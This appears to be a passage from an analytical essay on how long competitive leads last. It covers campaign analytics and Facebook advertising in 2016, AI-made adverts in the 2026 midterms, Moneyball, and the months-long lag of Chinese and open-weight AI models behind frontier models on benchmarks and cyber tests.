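In 2016 the campaign with the larger analytics operation lost. Kriegel now worked for Clinton, and Politico's *Hillary Clinton's 'Invisible Guiding Hand'* (2016) described a team of more than 60 analysts under him whose models guided much of her spending. The Washington Post's *Clinton's data-driven campaign relied heavily on an algorithm named Ada* (2016) reported that the algorithm ran about 400,000 simulations of the race a day to help decide where to send the candidate, her allies and her adverts. Clinton didn't visit Wisconsin during the general election campaign, and she didn't give Michigan serious attention until near the end.

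A large operation isn't necessarily a good one, and a model can do harm if staff trust it when its data are wrong. Many state polls in the Midwest included too few voters without a college degree and underestimated Trump's support. If Clinton's models had the same problem, they could have led her campaign to put its effort in the wrong places. It's hard to say what she would have gained from better information, since she also lost Pennsylvania, where she campaigned heavily.

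Trump probably had better tools for one task, advertising on Facebook. Bloomberg's *Trump's Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees* (2018) described an internal Facebook analysis of both campaigns' advertising from June to November 2016. Trump's campaign spent $44 million and Clinton's $28 million. His staff ran 5.9 million versions of their adverts, many of them small variations that they tested against one another, while hers ran 66,000. Trump's staff also made more use of Facebook's system for finding people likely to do what an advertiser wants, such as donate.

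Andrew Bosworth, who had run Facebook's advertising business in 2016, wrote in a memo that became public in 2020 that Trump won because he "ran the single best digital ad campaign I've ever seen". Bosworth knew the advertising system very well and could see how skilfully the campaign used it, but he could not see how many people changed their vote. His job also gave him some reason to believe that advertising works.

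The evidence on votes is mixed. *Politics in the Facebook Era* (Liberini, Redoano and colleagues, 2020) uses the daily prices Facebook charged advertisers during the 2016 campaign to estimate how intensely different groups of users were exposed to political advertising. The price of reaching a group rises when campaigns compete for it. The study compares these estimates with a large election survey. Among Facebook users, heavier targeting by gender, location and political views was associated with undecided voters moving to Trump and with Republicans turning out. The association was strongest among people without a college education.

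This is the best evidence that Trump's Facebook advertising worked, and an effect on undecided voters in the Midwest is what it would have needed to decide the election. But nobody assigned the adverts at random. Campaigns may advertise heavily to a group because they can tell it is already shifting, and advert prices also depend on demand from companies selling to the same people. The experiment that removed political adverts from Facebook feeds in 2020 had a much stronger design and found no detectable effect on votes. Both results can be true, since voters had firmer opinions of Trump in 2020 than in 2016, but the earlier one calls for more caution.

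#### Cambridge Analytica

Many accounts conflate Trump's Facebook advertising with the work of Cambridge Analytica, which his campaign paid about $6 million. The firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. It proposed matching adverts to personalities, for example by showing an anxious person a message about burglary. But buying and testing adverts on Facebook doesn't require personality profiles, and Facebook's own system handled much of the search for receptive people.

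There is little evidence that the campaign used the profiles. Brad Parscale, its digital director, told the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2017 that he didn't think they worked. Cambridge Analytica's executives conceded that year that they hadn't used psychological profiling for Trump, despite the later boasts of Nix, their chief executive. CBS News reported in 2018 that the campaign had come to prefer the Republican Party's voter data to the firm's. Parscale and the party had an interest in taking the credit, but the executives' admission made their own product look less valuable.

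The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, examined the firm's records after seizing its equipment. In a letter to Parliament in October 2020, the Commissioner reported that the firm and its parent company, SCL, had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. The firm's claim to hold up to 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults appeared to be exaggerated. Some of its staff doubted its models' accuracy and worried about their leaders' public statements. The regulator was looking for breaches of the law and didn't try to measure the firm's effect on votes, but its findings make it unlikely that the firm had a large secret capability.

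*Could Cambridge Analytica Have Delivered Donald Trump's 2016 Presidential Victory?* (Laterza, 2021) argues that sceptics have dismissed the firm too quickly, concentrating on online personality profiling and neglecting the rest of its work, including interviews and close study of the communities it wanted to influence. Laterza also points to a Channel 4 investigation that claimed to have found a Cambridge Analytica database on almost 200 million American voters and signs that Trump's campaign had used it to discourage support for Clinton.

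These are reasonable grounds for looking at the whole operation, but they don't show that it changed the result. Laterza accepts that we will probably never know whether it did, because the firm's models and data aren't open to scrutiny. He therefore asks whether the firm may have developed tools that could have given Trump a significant advantage, which is much easier to establish than that it gave him one. He relies mainly on a memoir by the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, who left the firm in the second half of 2014, about two years before the election. Wylie could describe how the firm built its early models, but he wasn't there to see what the Trump campaign did with them.

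Personality targeting might have worked if the campaign had used it. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested it with Facebook adverts that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had "liked" to find users who were probably extroverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and showed them adverts written for their own personality type or the opposite one. Matched adverts produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases.

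Those gains are relative to very low rates. The experiment with a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Buying make-up or downloading a game is also a different decision from choosing a president.

*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) also points out that Matz and colleagues chose an audience for each advert, but Facebook's software decided which members of that audience saw it. If the software showed the matched advert to people who were more likely to buy, a difference between the two groups of people would look like an effect of personality matching. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, because extroverts and introverts each responded better to their own version. The objection makes the size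 of the gain uncertain, but it doesn't show that matching fails.

Suppose that ordinary digital adverts raise a candidate's vote share by 0.7 points, as Coppock, Green and Porter estimated from four field experiments. That widens the candidate's lead by 1.4 points. If personality matching increased the effect by half, it would add another 0.7 points to the lead, slightly less than Trump's lead in Wisconsin and about equal to his lead in Pennsylvania. This generous calculation assumes that the adverts reached the whole electorate, that matching raises votes as much as it raised purchases, and that Clinton's adverts did nothing to offset the effect. The size of Trump's lead therefore doesn't rule out a decisive effect. The best reason to doubt one is that the campaign probably didn't use the method.

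#### Why so many things decided 2016

Clinton lost the three states by a combined 78,000 votes or so, out of almost 14 million. Any factor that gained Trump slightly more than 0.8 points in all three was necessary for his victory, and many factors might have done so. For example, eleven days before the election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau was examining more emails connected with Clinton. In *The Comey Letter Probably Cost Clinton the Election*, Nate Silver (2017) noted that her national lead fell by about 3 points in the following week, and argued that the letter would have been decisive even if it had caused only 1 point of that drop.

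As with Kennedy's narrow win in 1960, several factors could each have been necessary for Trump's victory. If the FBI letter, his Facebook adverts and Clinton's neglect of Wisconsin and Michigan had each been worth 1 point to him in all three states, removing any one of them would have made him lose, but it would not make sense to credit each with a third of the victory. Other factors helped Clinton, including her larger field operation, and Trump's final lead was the net effect of them all.

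A tool with a small effect can therefore decide a close election, but an effect that small is hard to detect. Changing the result in 2016 would have taken about 0.4 points of vote share. The Florida experiment on digital adverts had a standard error of 0.85 points, so an experiment of that size would almost certainly have missed a 0.4-point effect. Analytics probably didn't decide the 2012 election, but the evidence is too weak to say whether Trump's Facebook advertising decided the 2016 one.

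### 2026: the party that used more AI

In the 2026 midterm elections, Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats. A survey of political consultants found that 64 per cent of Republicans used it every day at work, compared with 49 per cent of Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Republican strategists used a service called Aaru to question simulated voters about candidates, events and adverts, which was much faster and cheaper than polling real people. They used another service, EyesOver, to follow opinion on social media. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks.

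The difference was much wider in advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political adverts, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 elections. By 11 October 2026 it had counted $137 million, spent on 220 adverts. Republican campaigns and groups ran 81 per cent of the adverts and spent 88 per cent of the money (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total after the election was $187 million, and 90 per cent of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

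These counts miss a lot of AI use. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted adverts that disclosed their use of AI, that news reports had identified, or that looked artificial to trained staff. This method easily finds a fake video of an opponent but is likely to miss an advert whose script came from a chatbot. If Democrats used AI mostly for work that voters never see, the figures exaggerate the difference between the parties.

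Consultants thought the less visible uses of AI were more valuable. One Republican pollster told NOTUS that AI would show up in how campaigns ran and how efficiently consultants worked, not in adverts. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites another survey, in which only 15 per cent of consultants said producing creative content had been a valuable use of the technology.

It is fair to say that Republicans led in adopting AI, especially for making adverts, but this doesn't show that they had better tools or that their campaigns were more persuasive. Democrats had spent years running experiments on which adverts persuade people, and groups on their side were among those using chatbots to text voters.

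#### The result

Democrats gained nine Senate seats, leaving Republicans with 44 of the 100. Democrats also won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 45 or more, and won the national House vote by 14.1 points. It was only the fifth time since the Second World War that a party had taken both chambers in a midterm (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

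Two of the winners had been targets of well-known AI fakes. In Georgia, the Republican Mike Collins had released a video that falsely showed Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff beat Collins. In Texas, an advert for Ken Paxton had shown an AI-generated James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. Talarico became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1988.

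Before the election, strategists and experts told reporters that AI adverts appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*). Afterwards, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts and had a lot left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). A companion piece, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), adds that AI companies gathered data during the campaign that would help them target future adverts at very specific audiences. Strategists and companies that hope to sell more of these adverts have an obvious reason to say that a defeat taught them something useful.

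The adverts may also have hurt the campaigns that ran them. In a poll for a foundation linked to the consultants' trade association, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Even for an AI copy of a candidate's own voice, 84 per cent said the same. According to the Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), Democrats mostly avoided AI adverts and tried to use the Republicans' adverts as evidence that the party couldn't be trusted.

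But people's views on what campaigns should do are a poor guide to how adverts affect them. Campaigns keep paying for negative adverts even though voters have long told pollsters they dislike them. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters might absorb false claims from an advert even when they recognised it as AI-generated. He thought Republicans had been quicker to use the technology partly because their voters were less likely to object to it.

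#### How much the adverts could have done

The AI adverts were a small part of the campaign. Spending on all political adverts had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*, and $187 million is only about 6 per cent of even that early total.

If Republicans accounted for 88 per cent of that spending, as they did up to October, they spent about $165 million. At $200 per net vote, the figure Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, this would gain them, as a rough estimate, about 820,000 votes. The Democrats led the national House vote by 16.9 million.

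Most of those 820,000 votes would not be due to AI, since conventional adverts in the same airtime would also have won votes. If AI made each advert 50% more persuasive than the one it replaced, a generous assumption, it would account for about 270,000 of the votes. If it only made adverts cheaper to produce, it would matter less. Hewitt and colleagues assumed a production cost of $15,000 per advert. Saving all of that on 220 adverts would free $3.3 million, enough to win about 16,500 votes nationwide. Some adverts cost far more to make, and a small campaign that couldn't otherwise afford any might gain a good deal. But airtime was the main expense for the well-funded groups behind most of the spending.

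#### Why the defeat doesn't show that the tools failed

The Republicans would probably have lost in 2026 whatever tools they used. One poll shortly before the election put Trump's approval at a record low of 31 per cent. The war with Iran had begun in February, and in early October 74 per cent of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, up from 43 per cent in January. *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (Landers, 2026) described the result as a rebuke of the president. Mike Madrid, a former Republican strategist who opposes Trump, told Mesa that the vote was "all against the Republicans" and that nothing about it was positive for the Democrats.

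If AI had gained the Republicans half a point, they would have lost the national House vote by 14.6 points without it instead of 14.1, and nobody could have detected the difference from the result. The same is true if AI had cost them half a point. The Democrats' actual lead was about 5 points larger than the 8.9 points in the final polling average. Districts where one party had no candidate may explain part of that gap, but the gap is about ten times the size of a half-point effect.

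Higher spending didn't prevent Republican losses either. Between 28 September and 11 October, advertisers on the Republican side spent $267 million on Senate races, compared with $196 million on the Democratic side. The gap had been even wider in the previous two weeks, at $113 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Few people would conclude from this that campaign money is useless. The Democrats had also caught up in the number of broadcast adverts by October despite spending less. They could do this because American law gives candidates cheaper airtime than outside groups, which paid for much of the Republican advertising.

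Comparing individual races doesn't solve the problem. Talarico was among the candidates whom opponents faked most often in AI adverts, and he won a seat that Democrats hadn't held for decades. But Republican groups made those adverts because they were worried about losing Texas. A comparison of races with many AI adverts and races with few would mostly reflect where the party running the adverts was in trouble, and could make a useful advert look harmful.

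A campaign could get a much better answer by running its AI adverts in randomly chosen television markets and conventional adverts with the same message everywhere else. Pacific Standard reports that campaigns have been reluctant to experiment with television mainly because they would have to leave some markets to their opponents. This test avoids that problem because every market would still see the campaign's adverts. However, if one kind of advert was better, some markets would get the worse one.

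## How fast rivals copy or offset a lead

A rival can respond to a capability gap by copying the capability or by offsetting it, which means cancelling its effect some other way. When Republicans ran AI adverts in 2026, Democrats could have bought the same software and made their own. Most instead tried to offset the adverts by using them as evidence that Republicans couldn't be trusted.

To copy a tool, a rival has to know what it is, which secrecy can prevent for a while. Romney's analysts, for example, never worked out what Obama's advertising buyers were doing. The rival also needs any scarce inputs, such as advanced computer chips, and people with the right skills. Much of that skill is tacit, learned by doing the work and hard to write down. Patents, contracts and export licences can make copying illegal. Finally, the rival's leaders have to believe the tool matters, which is difficult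 in an organisation that has just won without it.

Offsetting a lead takes less knowledge than copying it. A shop that loses customers to a competitor with better forecasts can cut its prices without understanding the forecasts. But the shop has to notice the loss and have money to spare. An advantage too small to detect may therefore last longer.

The value of a lead also depends on how many contests take place before it disappears. A lead that takes rivals three years to copy can help a party in at most one presidential election, but a baseball team in nearly 500 games.

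### The Democrats' data advantage

According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the national Democratic Party was still trying in the early 2000s to make up a ten-year Republican lead in building a national voter file. Its first attempt, Demzilla, was a disappointment, and one state party after another turned to a rival system called the Voter Activation Network, or VAN. A shared supplier like this speeds up copying within a party, because every campaign gets each improvement without building it. It does much less to spread tools between parties if it works for only one side, as VAN did.

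By 2012 the Democrats were well ahead in digital, data and analytics. Good Authority describes a study of campaign staff that found Democratic campaigns hired 503 people for such jobs between 2004 and 2012, while Republican campaigns hired 123. Very few of these people did this work on more than one campaign, so the Democrats tended to lose their experts after each election. Of the 339 who did it for Obama in 2012, only 22 per cent had mainly worked in politics before. Another 17 per cent came from the commercial sector and 14 per cent from technology or data analytics firms. Republicans could recruit from companies too, but hardly anyone had applied these skills to elections.

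Even Obama's campaign, the leader in technology, had to keep rebuilding its lead. In *Prototype Politics*, a history of the two parties' use of technology, Kreiss (2016) quotes Michael Slaby, a senior technology official in both of Obama's campaigns. Slaby said the team could not simply set up the 2008 operation again, because parts of it had been imperfect and "the world moves on us".

Kreiss attributes part of the difference between the parties to culture. Culture Digitally's *Political Prototypes* explains his idea of a prototype, a past campaign that party members treat as proof that technology wins elections. The Democrats' prototype was Howard Dean's unsuccessful run for the presidential nomination in 2004, which attracted talented programmers, persuaded the party to invest in technology, and led to business opportunities for former staff. Republicans had no equivalent, and after winning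 in 2004 few of them saw a need to reinvest.

Losing in 2012 changed Republicans' minds. The Republican National Committee (RNC) announced a review that December and published it in March 2013. *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013) reports that the review drew on more than 36,000 online surveys and the views of more than 225 consultants. Parts of it covered generating better data, building a data analytics institute, and training campaign managers and state party staff to use data. Good Morning America reported that the party was trying to recruit a chief technology officer from Silicon Valley by 1 May. Romney had only a few months to match Obama's technology, as The Commercial Dispatch noted, but the party now had more than three years.

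Money and a plan did not produce skilled staff quickly. Fortune (June 2015) reported that Democrats still had the advantage in digital talent. But by 2016 the Republican Party's voter data was good enough that Trump's campaign preferred it to Cambridge Analytica's. The campaign didn't try to match Clinton's large team of analysts and relied instead on Facebook's advertising system, which anyone could pay to use, so it came closer to offsetting her lead than to copying it.

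The Democrats' lead in campaign technology lasted two presidential elections, and by the third the Republicans had copied or offset it. Ten years later, the Republicans were adopting new tools faster than the Democrats. Neither party has kept a general lead for much longer than a decade.

### Baseball's undervalued skill

Baseball allows a more precise measurement, because the salaries teams pay show how much they value each skill. In the early 2000s the Oakland Athletics won many games on a small budget by hiring batters with a high on-base percentage, which measures how often a batter avoids being out. Other teams paid more for slugging percentage, a measure of how many bases a batter gains from hits. Michael Lewis described Oakland's method in his 2003 book *Moneyball*.

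*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (Hakes and Sauer, 2006) compared what teams paid for each skill with how much it helped them win. Outside the Beltway's *Moneyball Confirmed* quotes its results for the first four seasons studied. In a model of the logarithm of salary, the coefficients for slugging ranged from 2.05 to 3.10, and those for on-base percentage ranged from −0.13 to 1.36 and did not differ reliably from zero. A batter with a slugging percentage of .500 therefore earned about 23 to 36 per cent more than a similar batter with .400, while the same difference in on-base percentage changed salary by between −1 and 15 per cent.

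*A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* reports Hakes and Sauer's finding that teams no longer underpaid for on-base percentage in the season after *Moneyball* came out. Oakland had used its discovery for several years while few other teams understood it, but lost the advantage about a year after the book was published.

Later research makes this story less certain. *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer* (Audette, 2020) reproduced the original results, but newer data cast doubt on how well the model applies to other periods. *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, by Holmes, Simmons and Berri, found no long-term change in the pay for on-base percentage among free agents, who can sign with any team. By contrast, a study that Baseball Prospectus describes found that on-base percentage rarely predicted free agents' pay between 1996 and 2002 but did so much more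 regularly from 2003. Part of the difficulty is that both statistics count hits, so it is hard to separate what teams pay for each.

If every baseball team copies the same method and wants the same skill, the price of that skill may rise above its value. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* points out that a manager who applies the once-clever method may then be temporarily worse off than one who ignored analytics.

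Oakland's advantage was unusually easy to copy because it depended only on knowledge. Every team could see every player's statistics and hire from the same pool. An AI company's lead depends on knowledge too, but also on chips that not everyone can buy.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a gap between AI developers as a lag in months, by finding when the leader first released a model that performed as well as the follower's best. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap a good deal because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

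CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focuses on skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results on separate skills.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
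|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
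| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Chinese developers therefore lagged by between three and eight months, depending on the model and the test. By DW's account, they were once up to five years behind. It is less clear whether the gap was still closing in 2026. It widened slightly after October 2025 on Epoch AI's overall measure, but UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills, which had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed.

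The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro looked eight months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the British and American institutes reported that K3 was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

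The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI was first with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google led again from 19 February 2026 until OpenAI passed it on 5 March. Google's two leads lasted 23 and 14 days. Most of these changes were by about a point or less on an index where each score is uncertain by several points, so some of them may not be real, but either way no company had much of a lead. In June, Claude Fable 5 was first on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

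### Why months, scores and usefulness disagree

*China narrowing AI gap with US*, an October 2026 article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent. The same month Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is compatible with China Daily's figure.

A gap in scores depends on how hard the tests are. CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

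p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

This is the difference form of the contest success function, with the task in place of the rival. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were about 14 times as high. The table shows what that means for tasks of different difficulty.

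| DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 5% | 43% | 38 points |
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but two models look nearly equal on a test that is easy for both or almost impossible for both. In CAISI's July results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored between 96 and 99 per cent on three sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80. An average can therefore show a shrinking gap just because it includes tests that every model now passes. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that an estimate by Bloomberg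 Intelligence, a research firm, fell from 9 to 6 per cent in one month. That drop is more likely to reflect new releases and the choice of tests than a steady trend.

A gap in scores can also change while the time lag stays the same. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google had passed that score five months earlier, and the best American model was 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, though K2.6 was still five months behind. If the leaders speed up, a follower can stay five months behind while falling further behind in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the same point about GLM-5.2, which matched a model 3.4 months older but was 9 points below the leader.

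A gap in usefulness can be larger than a gap in average progress, because many tasks are worth little until they are finished. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, about 60 per cent as far as the strongest American models, which averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. In another test, the strongest models ran any code they chose on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

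For other jobs, an older capability is enough, and then price matters more than which model is better at harder tasks. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of similar ability released five months earlier. At those prices, a company with a million such tasks would pay $280,000 instead of $12.5 million. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

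This fall in price is not mainly a Chinese advantage, because the leaders also learn to do old tasks cheaply. CAISI found that OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini was about as capable as V4 Pro, and that across seven tests V4 Pro cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A campaign or small company that cannot afford today's best model can therefore expect to afford an equally good one fairly soon, although its richer rival will have a better one by then.

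### How followers catch up

Publishing a model gives rivals a starting point. Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it built the next version from the same base model and improved only the post-training. A competitor could also start from GLM-5.2, but it would have to work out the post-training for itself, which takes tacit skill.

Companies can get that skill by hiring. In 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals by offering very high pay. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, nearly equal to the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Meta also had enormous computing power, so this doesn't show what the new staff could have done without it.

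In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for an answer once and can use it many times. But it still takes computing power and can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Because a student model can only learn from a teacher that already exists, distillation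 by itself can help a rival stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic also blamed unauthorised distillation when it called for tighter export controls. Each side has a reason to prefer its own account, since American companies would gain from restrictions on their competitors and Chinese developers would like credit for their work.

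The effects of making distillation harder are better evidence of how much it contributes. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If distillation had contributed little, blocking it should not have caused much delay. But this is one anonymous account of one late model, and AI models are often late for ordinary reasons. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did badly on the hardest cyber tasks. One possible reason is that American models often refuse such requests, leaving fewer answers to learn from.

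Theft can transfer a capability more completely. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a close copy. Stealing an AI model's weights would be even quicker, because the thief would have a working model rather than instructions for making one. At meetings in China in July 2026, American officials used a looser definition of theft, warning that some collection of model outputs could amount to stealing intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments. The dispute is mostly about distillation, so it provides little evidence on whether anyone has stolen weights.

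Independent discovery is the hardest route to block, and the clearest example comes from the leading AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later the same month. UK AISI said both models brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent to Mythos Preview's 66 on a set of hacking challenges and 78 to its 80 on PortBench, but 41 to its 57 at building working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI probably had no access to Mythos Preview and could hardly have copied it in a few weeks. More probably, both companies had been working along similar lines with similar resources.

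### What could keep a lead open

These measurements all start from a model's release, so they could understate the leaders' advantage. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that seems six months behind is really nine months behind what the leader can do. Followers have unreleased models too, so the error depends on the difference between the two delays, and outsiders seldom know either. Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much a company can hold back. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench, but 38 points behind Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on that test, so the public comparison would have misled only someone who looked at Anthropic alone.

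Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Restricting access prevents distillation by outsiders, who can't collect answers from a model they can't use. But it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery, and it means giving up sales. By June, Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release with extra safeguards.

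A temporary lead can still be valuable if its holder uses the time to do something lasting. UK AISI calls the lag of open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair software before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If the repairs work, attackers gain less from their later progress. But published repairs can also help attackers use weaker models to exploit flaws that someone else found. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

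UK AISI also warns that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The models that GLM-5.2 had matched came out before that jump. In July, only about three months after the jump, Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. This is the first sign of how soon open-weight models might catch up, though one success in ten is still far from equality.

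#### Chips and export controls

The concentration of computing power is the strongest reason to expect a more durable lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Followers can't copy computing capacity from published research, and the United States limits what computing hardware Chinese companies can buy.

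So far, followers have needed far less computing power than leaders to reach the same performance. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six months later. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than other leaders did. Even a ratio of 20 would suggest that a shortage of chips delays a follower much less than one might expect. Bloomberg Intelligence describes efficiency as the Chinese companies' general strategy. It offsets the American advantage in chips without matching it, though the companies may accept somewhat weaker performance in return.

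Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using advanced chips now need a US licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

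People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. If each new model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out, Moonshot's lag then grows by a month every month until the next release.

| Time between releases | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
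|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 11 months |

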